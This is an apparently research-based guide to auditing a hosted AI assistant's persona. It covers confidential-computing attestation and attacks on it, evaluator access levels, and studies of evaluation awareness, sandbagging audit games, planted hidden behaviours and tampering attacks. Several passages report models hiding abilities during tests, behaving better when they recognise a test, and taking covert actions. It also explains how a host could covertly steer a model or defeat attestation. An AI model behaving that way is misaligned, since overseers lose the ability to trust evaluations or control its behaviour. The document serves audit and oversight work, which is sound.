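Some of this is already in use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes a policy naming the approved model, serving software and system prompt versions. The policy covers much of the table, though the description doesn't mention vector files. The same paper says Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. Meta uses attestation in Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp.

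McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the protection slows ordinary serving by about 5% to 7%. They work with Tinfoil, which sells this kind of hosting. They also report a slowdown of 33% to 38% with the vLLM-Lens plug-in attached, including on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Most of that slowdown comes from turning off a vLLM feature that records the GPU's instructions once and replays them for each token. The plug-in turns this feature off because its hooks don't run during a replay.

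Turning off replay slows generation even without the protection. In one test, a run took 0.445 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 1.567 seconds with the plug-in. An operator who sees replies suddenly take three times as long could ask the host whether it has installed a hook. A more careful engineer could use software such as EasySteer, which slows generation much less.

### Attacks on attestation

The host has physical access to its servers, which gives it an advantage in attacking them. Academic researchers demonstrated one such attack, *TEE.fail*, by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let someone run an AI model unprotected while it still appeared protected. Intel (2025) responded that its technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. That response doesn't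 help a customer who distrusts the host, though it may reassure a host worried about outsiders. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports another attack, in which such a device feeds old encrypted data back to the processor.

Some attacks need only software. A flaw in AMD's hardware security protections, disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD has issued firmware updates, so a customer should also check that the host's machines have them.

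A host might also attest one machine and run the model on another. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the customer a genuine server while sending the data to a compromised one. The weakness affected Meta's system for WhatsApp. The counselling firm could therefore verify an unaltered model while its clients talk to a steered one.

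None of these attacks would make a steered reply match the approved model's reply. A firm that relies on attestation should therefore also recompute a random sample of real replies, using seeds it chose itself.

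## Choose the access that an audit of the persona needs

Even if the counselling firm has confirmed that its host runs the approved weights, prompt and software, it still has to show that this setup has the character the firm advertises. The access an auditor needs depends on the exact claim. "The assistant disagrees with clients when they need it" describes how a product behaves. "The model has no hidden tendency to make clients dependent on it" describes a disposition that might appear in only a few conversations. "Nobody can turn it into a flatterer" is about what other people can do to the model.

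| Claim | Least access that could support it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product behaves this way | Black-box access to the product as served, with its prompt and settings disclosed | Rare failures, and whether the model behaves differently under test |
| The model has no hidden disposition | Control of the raw text the model reads, a fine-tuning service, read access to activations, and the training data | Whatever the auditor's tools miss |
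| Nobody can switch the persona | The strongest access held by anyone the claim covers | Attacks that the auditor didn't try |

The last claim is almost never true as stated, because anyone with write access can add a vector. An auditor can test a narrower version, such as "no user can switch the persona by typing". The firm has to rely on approvals, logs and attestation to guard against the host's engineers, since the model is unlikely to resist steering.

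Black-box testing has a statistical limit even for the claim about the product. If an assistant fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 test conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 150 failed conversations a year for a firm whose assistant handles 50,000.

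### Access levels AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without harmlessness training, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, intended behaviour, topics left out of the training data, and the safety measures in place | At least 20 business days |
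| AL2 adds | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, and the filters' responses | Sampling settings, tool configurations, and details of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 adds | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

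Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. White-box access is more experimental, and they write that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model.

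An auditor should ask for specific kinds of access as well as naming a level. In Charnock and colleagues' general scheme, reading activations counts as grey-box access and changing them as white-box. But their list for AL2, the grey-box level, omits activations, so an auditor granted AL2 might be unable to measure where a conversation falls along a persona vector. The labels also vary between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. A request for "read access to the residual stream at layers 20 to 40, in the configuration clients use" is less likely to be misunderstood.

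The levels were also designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, which have different priorities from a persona audit. A version without harmlessness training helps to show what a model could do if it stopped refusing, but the firm's clients never use that version. A persona auditor should also request the chat template and any steering vectors that the host applies, because either can change a persona and none of the lists includes them.

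### Questionnaires

The easiest black-box test is to ask the model about its own character. The firm could give the assistant a personality questionnaire or ask whether it would challenge a client who wanted to stop taking medication. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) tested how closely such answers correspond to behaviour.

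Kocielnik and colleagues had four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters play two games. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can earn more but risks a loss. In separate conversations, the models answered two questionnaires, one about personality in general and one about willingness to take risks. The researchers steered the models with the same vectors in the games and the questionnaires, and counted an effect as clear only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

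| Source of the steering vectors | Clear effects on the games | Clear effects on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Vectors made from descriptions, including one made with the recipe for persona vectors, changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played the games. Vectors made from the models' own choices did the opposite, and they kept only 7% of their effect from one game to the other. Vectors made from instructions seemed to affect both the games and the questionnaires, but much of their effect on the games came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed those cues, 32% of the effect remained.

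They then combined a vector B that changes behaviour with a vector S that changes self-report:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS, rescaled to length one

Suppose B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5. Combining them with a minus sign gives (0.5, −0.5), or (0.71, −0.71) after rescaling. Adding this vector should make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious. In the experiments, combinations with a minus sign pushed behaviour and self-report in opposite directions 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

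So a host could steer a model to give reassuring answers to a questionnaire while it behaves worse. This finding applies to steered models and covers only one trait, single decisions and fairly small models. The effects are also measured against random vectors, so a clear effect may not be large. The gap between self-report and behaviour may be narrower for traits such as flattery, because flattery consists of the words in a reply, and vectors made from descriptions do change those words. Training may also link self-report to behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking.

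A questionnaire can therefore detect some changes, but a good score is weak evidence of how a product behaves. The auditor should write the client's message about stopping medication, send it to the assistant, and read the reply.

### Models that recognise a test

Even in a realistic test conversation, a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would with a client. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release), which Willison quotes, Haiku had often remarked that the scenarios were tests,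 so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

Anthropic has used steering to investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These representations were active when the model read a set of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed them, the model remarked on being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

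The effects in later models have been small. According to the commentator akulakov, suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview slightly increased deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7 than in Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, but called it modest.

Read access is enough to find test awareness that the model doesn't mention. hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. Another summary, by Failure First, reports 7.6% of audit turns. Both could be right, because one transcript contains several turns, but a reviewer should check both figures against the card before relying on them.

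The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always verbalise. In Claude Sonnet 5, tests and real use appear to be largely distinguishable from the internal representations, though Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

If a model misbehaves more under this kind of steering, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. The vector may instead have removed something useful, since a representation of "fake or suspicious content" probably also helps a model to be wary of a real scam. Strong steering can also damage a model generally. Suppose the counselling assistant approves of a dangerous plan in 2% of tests, and in 6% after the auditor suppresses evaluation awareness. If random vectors of the same length also raise the rate to 6%, the result is weak evidence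 about the role of awareness. If the rate stays at 2% with random vectors, the auditor has better evidence, but should still check whether the steered model has become more gullible.

There is also evidence that safer scores can reflect a real improvement. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Sonnet 4.5 also improved on some tests that give the model too little context to distinguish them from ordinary use. He still thinks awareness of being tested affected some of the other results.

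The firm may therefore get a better black-box test by replaying real conversations, with clients' consent, up to the point where a choice matters and seeing what the assistant does next. This gives the model few clues that it is being tested, although an unusual message added by the auditor could still reveal the test. An auditor with read access but no write access can also measure how strongly the model represents being tested, and compare the level in the audit with the level in real conversations. If the levels are similar, awareness of the test is less likely to have distorted the result.

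### Searching for a hidden disposition

An auditor looking for a hidden disposition has to find the conversations that reveal it. Casper and colleagues argue that this takes more than black-box access. Black-box testing can find an input that causes a failure, but there are far too many possible inputs for it to rule failures out. White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for bad inputs, study the model's internal states, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

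In one of their examples of sycophancy, an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The only evidence black-box tests can give against this is examples in which the model doesn't do it. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them.

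The logic is sound, but the classifier will probably succeed, because a user's politics help to predict what the user will say next, and a capable model is therefore likely to represent them. That success doesn't show that the model panders. If the classifier does fail, it could also be because it was too simple. Read access is more useful here for choosing which conversations to try.

Researchers have tested auditors by giving them models with planted behaviours. In a game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed for high scores from its training process instead of doing what people wanted. Four teams are too few to show how much success depended on access and how much on skill.

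Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and the auditors lost. One team fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they hid an ability during tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. They identified one sandbagger but missed the other, and they wrongly accused all three honest models.

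The auditors then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. The probes had worked better than black-box methods on one sandbagger, although the distracting habits also triggered them. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models can't give reliable detection rates. The most successful method would also be hard to apply to a persona, because questions of character, unlike maths questions, usually have no correct answer to train on.

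Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced human teams with an AI agent to compare many tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Several of these behaviours would worry the counselling firm, such as flattering every user, trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and deferring to users who are wrong.

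The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
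| Many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to generate inputs. Tools that used activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating it. A confession under steering is therefore only a lead, as is a model's answer when asked whether it is being steered.

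These results are good evidence that an auditor should try black-box tools properly before asking for white-box ones. But a chat window isn't enough for the black-box tools used here. The auditor must be able to leave out the chat template to have the model continue plain text, and to open a user turn to have it write the user's next message. Many products allow neither, so the auditor should ask for control of the raw text that reaches the model.

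The advantage also depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. Half had learned it from documents describing it, and text continuation was especially good at recovering those descriptions. The other half had learned from example conversations, and among those with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding by chatting, since they appeared in ordinary replies. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour by fine-tuning, so the rates may not apply to a behaviour that a host adds by steering.

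White-box tools still helped in some cases. For example, in models that had learned a bias against AI regulation from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two black-box tools. The agent was a fairly small model and often used its tools poorly, so a skilled human might get more from activations.

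Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time. Suppose that the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden disposition, and that its audit would find one 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.10 × 0.42 ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

Repeating the same audit would help less than this formula suggests, because a tool that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again. A different kind of evidence, such as the training data, would add more. For example, black-box testers who didn't know whom the model served missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, but those loyalties were visible in the training data. The firm can ask only for the training data that its suppliers hold, because Llama's developer has the rest.

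### Testing whether someone can switch the persona

To test a claim that certain people can't change the persona, an auditor needs at least the access those people have. If customers can fine-tune the model, the auditor must be able to fine-tune it too. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends this.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue for going further. They compare AI testing with structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load. In their main experiment, they took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget dangerous biology. They attacked each with five methods that search for a prompt and six that tamper with the model by disturbing its activations, removing some weights or fine-tuning it.

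One of the best forgetting methods reduced the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor with only black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, while someone who could fine-tune the model could recover most of it. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

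Che and colleagues also tested whether they could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks not yet invented. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A tampering score is therefore a fairly safe upper estimate of what prompts can do, at least for these models. But all 65 come from one base model, and nearly all are checkpoints from eight training methods, so they are far from independent. The experiments measured knowledge and refusals, and a persona might respond differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered tampering attacks and defences into a single toolkit that measures how useful a model is after an attack, as well as how harmful.

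How much a tampering score matters depends on who can tamper with the model. The 66% score is an estimate of what anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could achieve. It may be far too pessimistic for a closed model that the public can reach only through a chat window, since the best known prompt reached 28%. An auditor should therefore report the two figures separately, just as the threat model separates the two kinds of access.

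### When steering is evidence about deployment

Critics of white-box audits can reasonably say that black-box tests observe the product as people use it, with its prompt, filters and settings in place, whereas steering might put the model into states that never occur in deployment. Mishra and colleagues proved that, for ordinary steering vectors, no prompt is likely to reproduce those states exactly.

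That objection doesn't apply if the host already steers the product. The firm's warmth vector is part of its assistant, so tests with the vector loaded are tests of the product. Large developers may steer their models too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic planned to modify queries and steer the model in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, so that it wouldn't help develop frontier models. After a strongly negative reaction, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and now visibly switches such users to an older model. An auditor of any hosted model should ask whether the provider steers it, and under what conditions.

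A steering result is also relevant to deployment if someone in the threat model could apply the same vector to the served copy. For the counselling firm, that includes engineers at the host. The result then measures how much harm those engineers could do, and the firm needs separate evidence about how likely they are to try. Suppressing evaluation awareness is relevant because it is meant to remove a difference between the test and real use. It needs the controls already described, since the suppressed state is itself artificial.

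In other cases, steering shows only that a model is fragile, meaning that it would behave badly if its activations changed in a certain way. For example, Failure First reports that adding vectors for positive emotions such as joy made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, though most people would expect the opposite. This is a direct warning to a host that plans to steer an agent to be more cheerful, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview becomes destructive when a user puts it in a good mood.

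An auditor with read access can check whether ordinary use comes close to the harmful state. Suppose that, in real conversations, the assistant's activations range from −2 to 5 along a vector for agreeableness. If steering makes the assistant approve of dangerous plans only beyond 12, the result mainly shows that the assistant is fragile under steering. If the approval begins at 4, some clients' conversations already reach that position, and the auditor should read those transcripts first. The overlap doesn't prove harm, because two activations can match along one vector and differ in every other direction.

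## Give auditors access and set the rules for it

An auditor of an open-weight model can often work without the host's help. The counselling firm's auditor could download Llama, load the firm's prompt, template and warmth vector, and recompute the activations from clients' transcripts. If the firm moved to a closed model, only the provider (here, the company that develops and hosts the model) could supply activations, and the provider would have good reasons to hesitate.

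### What a provider risks

The provider's model could leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure.

Activations reveal less than weights, but an auditor can still learn the width of the residual stream from the length of one activation vector, and the model's depth from the number of layers they can choose from. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

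Raw activations can also reveal the weights of a matrix if the auditor sees both its inputs and its outputs. Suppose one output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. If the inputs (1, 1) give 5 and (1, 2) give 8, the weights must be 2 and 3. A matrix with 8,192 inputs requires 8,192 independent examples, and each token supplies one, so a few long conversations could be enough. Recording only the residual stream between layers makes this much harder, because each layer combines several matrices with nonlinear steps.

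Users could lose their privacy, since SipIt can recover a prompt from its activations. An auditor can do this without the weights if allowed to send prompts and read the resulting activations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token message takes at most 2.56 million trials. A limit of 10,000 requests a day would make that take up to 256 days, but somebody with the weights could run the trials on their own machines. Averaging the activations over a reply hides the wording much better, but a score for suicidal thinking next to a client's name is sensitive even without the client's words.

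An auditor with write access could also misuse it, for example by switching off refusals to get dangerous instructions. Having the auditor work on a separate copy of the model protects customers' conversations from this misuse, but the instructions could still leak.

Auditors take risks too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluators have privacy from the provider. A provider that can read the test prompts could train the model on them, or turn off a hook whenever they arrive.

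### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, "medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table shows three of their access types.

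| Risk | Prompts and replies | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Manipulation of the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
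| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that being able to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They call their risk ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The ratings are probably too severe for a persona audit because they treat access to activations and access to weights together. Reading internals is rated a high theft risk mainly because someone could copy the weights. The examples of manipulation are poisoned data, backdoors and fine-tuning, which all leave lasting changes in a model. But a steering vector applied to a separate copy has no effect once the hook stops running. A provider should rate access to activations separately from access to weights.

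The paper also lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk except manipulation. Manipulation is one of the risks for which write access scores high, so an access agreement has to include controls for it.

### Four ways to grant access

| Method | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Data stays on the provider's machines, under its supervision | The provider can see what the auditor is testing, and its staff must give up time |
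| Restricted interface | The auditor gets scores or selected layers, not the weights | The auditor can't run a test that nobody built into the interface |
| Steerable endpoint with approved vectors | The weights stay with the provider, and so does control over what the auditor may change | Approval takes time and reveals the test |
| Confidential computing | Each side keeps its secrets inside protected hardware | Slower runs, legal work, code review, and trust in the chip maker |

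The provider of a steerable endpoint can approve a rule rather than a list of vectors. For example, the rule could allow any vector up to a certain length, at certain layers, on a separate copy of the model. Auditors need this flexibility because they also have to test random vectors for comparison, and nobody can describe in advance what a random vector will do. A rule also lets the auditor keep its own vectors private.

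*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines several of these methods. Its design has three parts. Confidential computing protects the model and the test while they run. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor analytical results without revealing the raw weights, and a controlled exit limits what can leave. For the counselling firm, an audit could run like this:

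1. The provider loads its model into an enclave, a protected part of the machine, and the auditor loads the test conversations. Both first check the attestation.
2. The auditor asks the interface how far each reply lies along an agreeableness vector. The interface reads the activations and computes the scores inside the enclave.
3. The exit checks that the output contains only permitted scores and is within the size limit, then releases it.

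The paper describes three arrangements that divide trust differently between the parties, so that more providers might agree to take part. According to the paper, the confidential-computing hardware and software are ready for production. The interface has been designed but not yet built or tested.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar system. McCann-Sayles and Verma say it would let auditors capture activations, steer the model, trace which parts of it handle each token, and compute gradients. The trial already described, which ran an interpretability plug-in on GLM-5.1 inside an enclave, shows that the hooks can work there, but GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so no provider had secret weights to protect. Confidential computing is also typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, because their weights take up several terabytes.

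### A pilot with a closed model

Google has tried confidential computing on a closed model, though the trial didn't include activations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with one GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied encrypted prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as self-harm and cyberattacks, and its staff judged the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own private prompts. The setup kept the prompts hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators.

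In the full design, each side reviews the other's code before it runs. Either side may black out parts of its code, and a program checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. But rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, which weakens the pilot as a model for auditing a provider that might cheat.

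Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that took under two hours to run once everything was set up. That trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so the later move to a closed model and private prompts was progress. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what companies have put in place.

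### A sample access agreement

The terms below would suit an audit of the counselling assistant on a closed model. The numbers are examples for the parties to negotiate.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant does not approve when a client plans to stop taking medication without advice. |
| Model | The auditor works on a separate copy with the weights, prompt, template and steering that clients' conversations use. |
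| Read access | The auditor may request scores along up to ten directions, at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the model's depth. |
| Write access | The interface builds vectors from the auditor's contrasting prompts and adds them at the same layers, up to an agreed strength. It also supplies random vectors of the same length. The auditor may not change the weights. |
| Clients' conversations | The provider scores them only with clients' consent. Individual scores go to the firm, and the auditor receives averages over at least 50 conversations. |
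| Logging | The provider logs each request's time, account, layers, strength and output size. Prompts stay encrypted, and a neutral third party may open them in a dispute. |
| Output limits | The auditor may take away replies to test prompts and up to 1 MB of scores a day, but no raw activations. |
| Duration | Access lasts 20 business days from the first successful test run. Credentials then expire automatically. |
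| Equal access | If the provider's staff used deeper access to test this claim, the auditor receives it too. |
| Publication | The auditor may publish its findings and what it could not check. The provider may request redactions for security or privacy, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
| End of the audit | The auditor deletes remaining data, and the provider closes the accounts and destroys the copy. |

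A provider can hide the number of layers by giving layer positions as percentages, and hide the width of the residual stream by building the vectors inside the interface, so that the auditor never handles their values. The auditor still needs attestation that the interface computes the scores correctly and that the copy matches the served model.

The output limit can't protect clients by itself. Ten directions at five layers give 50 scores per reply, or 100 bytes at two bytes each, so 1 MB holds the scores for 10,000 replies. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, such as Llama 3.3 70B, 1 MB also holds the raw activations of 61 tokens at one layer. Someone could reconstruct a client's short message from those activations, so the agreement has to forbid raw activations in the output as well as limit its volume.

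Encrypted prompts protect the auditor's test but make it harder for the provider to notice misuse. A provider worried about this could let the third party inspect a random sample of the prompts during the audit. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening the evaluator's staff, using hardware security keys and protecting good-faith research from legal liability.

### What Apollo Research and AVERI ask for

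In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI published three demands in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026):

- **Deeper access as a minimum.** Outside evaluators should get the model's raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.
- **Steerable endpoints.** If a developer uses steering to make a model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should get equivalent functionality.
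- **Parity.** Outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo Research's main argument is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, removing remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that evaluators need to edit a model's reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do, but it doesn't show that evaluators need access to activations. To support that claim, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which activations indicated unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned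 it at a rate of 0.8%.

Both organisations evaluate models or campaign for audits, so they have an interest in wider access. Parity is still a modest demand, because a developer that has steered a model in its own tests has already built the hook. Parity could also be a weak demand, since it gives an outside evaluator nothing if the developer never looks for a persona problem. An auditor should therefore ask for the access the claim requires and use parity as an additional guarantee.

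### What developers object to

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply. This is a fair objection to relying on outside audits alone, but a poor reason to restrict auditors' access, since limited access is part of why they know less than internal teams.

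Developers also object on grounds of security and trade secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show evaluators the information privately and let them publish evidence and conclusions. This keeps the information from the public, but the developer still has to trust the evaluator with it. Enclaves and output limits can reduce the trust required.

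### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving outside evaluators a right to access activations. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it make commitments about models with systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.4 of its Safety and Security chapter, adequate access for evaluators includes activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate, and at least 20 business days is adequate time for most evaluations. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators should also get adequate access, information and time.

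The words "as appropriate" are open to dispute because, as Hurel and colleagues note, the Code doesn't define appropriate access. Apollo Research wants official guidance on what Appendix 3.5 requires. The Code concerns large-scale risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A persona steered to make millions of people dependent might count as harmful manipulation, but a small firm's overly agreeable assistant probably would not.

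Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider hasn't supplied enough information. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, and it can demand access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. This could include activations, though the article doesn't name them. The Commission must set out the detailed arrangements in implementing acts, so providers will need to check those for the exact procedure.

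California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

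| Rule | Does it reach activations? | Must a provider disclose steering in a deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Yes, as appropriate, for evaluators of systemic risk | No duty that names steering |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Possibly, for the Commission and its experts | Not to the public, though the Commission could ask |
| California, SB 53 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No |

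The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office, for each model, a report that includes the system prompt. A provider could comply and still leave out a steering vector, unless the vector was part of a safety measure that the report had to describe. A provider with customers in Illinois should also check the final text of that state's SB 315 for both points.

An operator that wants to know about steering should therefore use its contract to require the provider to disclose it. The provider should have to disclose the vectors, layers, strengths and conditions that switch steering on, and give notice before changing any of them. The requirement should also cover steering that the provider considers protective. Anthropic, for example, planned to steer Claude Fable 5 in some conversations as a safeguard without telling the user, but abandoned the plan.

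### What evaluators get in practice

Auditors have usually had shallower access, and for less time, than the Code suggests. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints.

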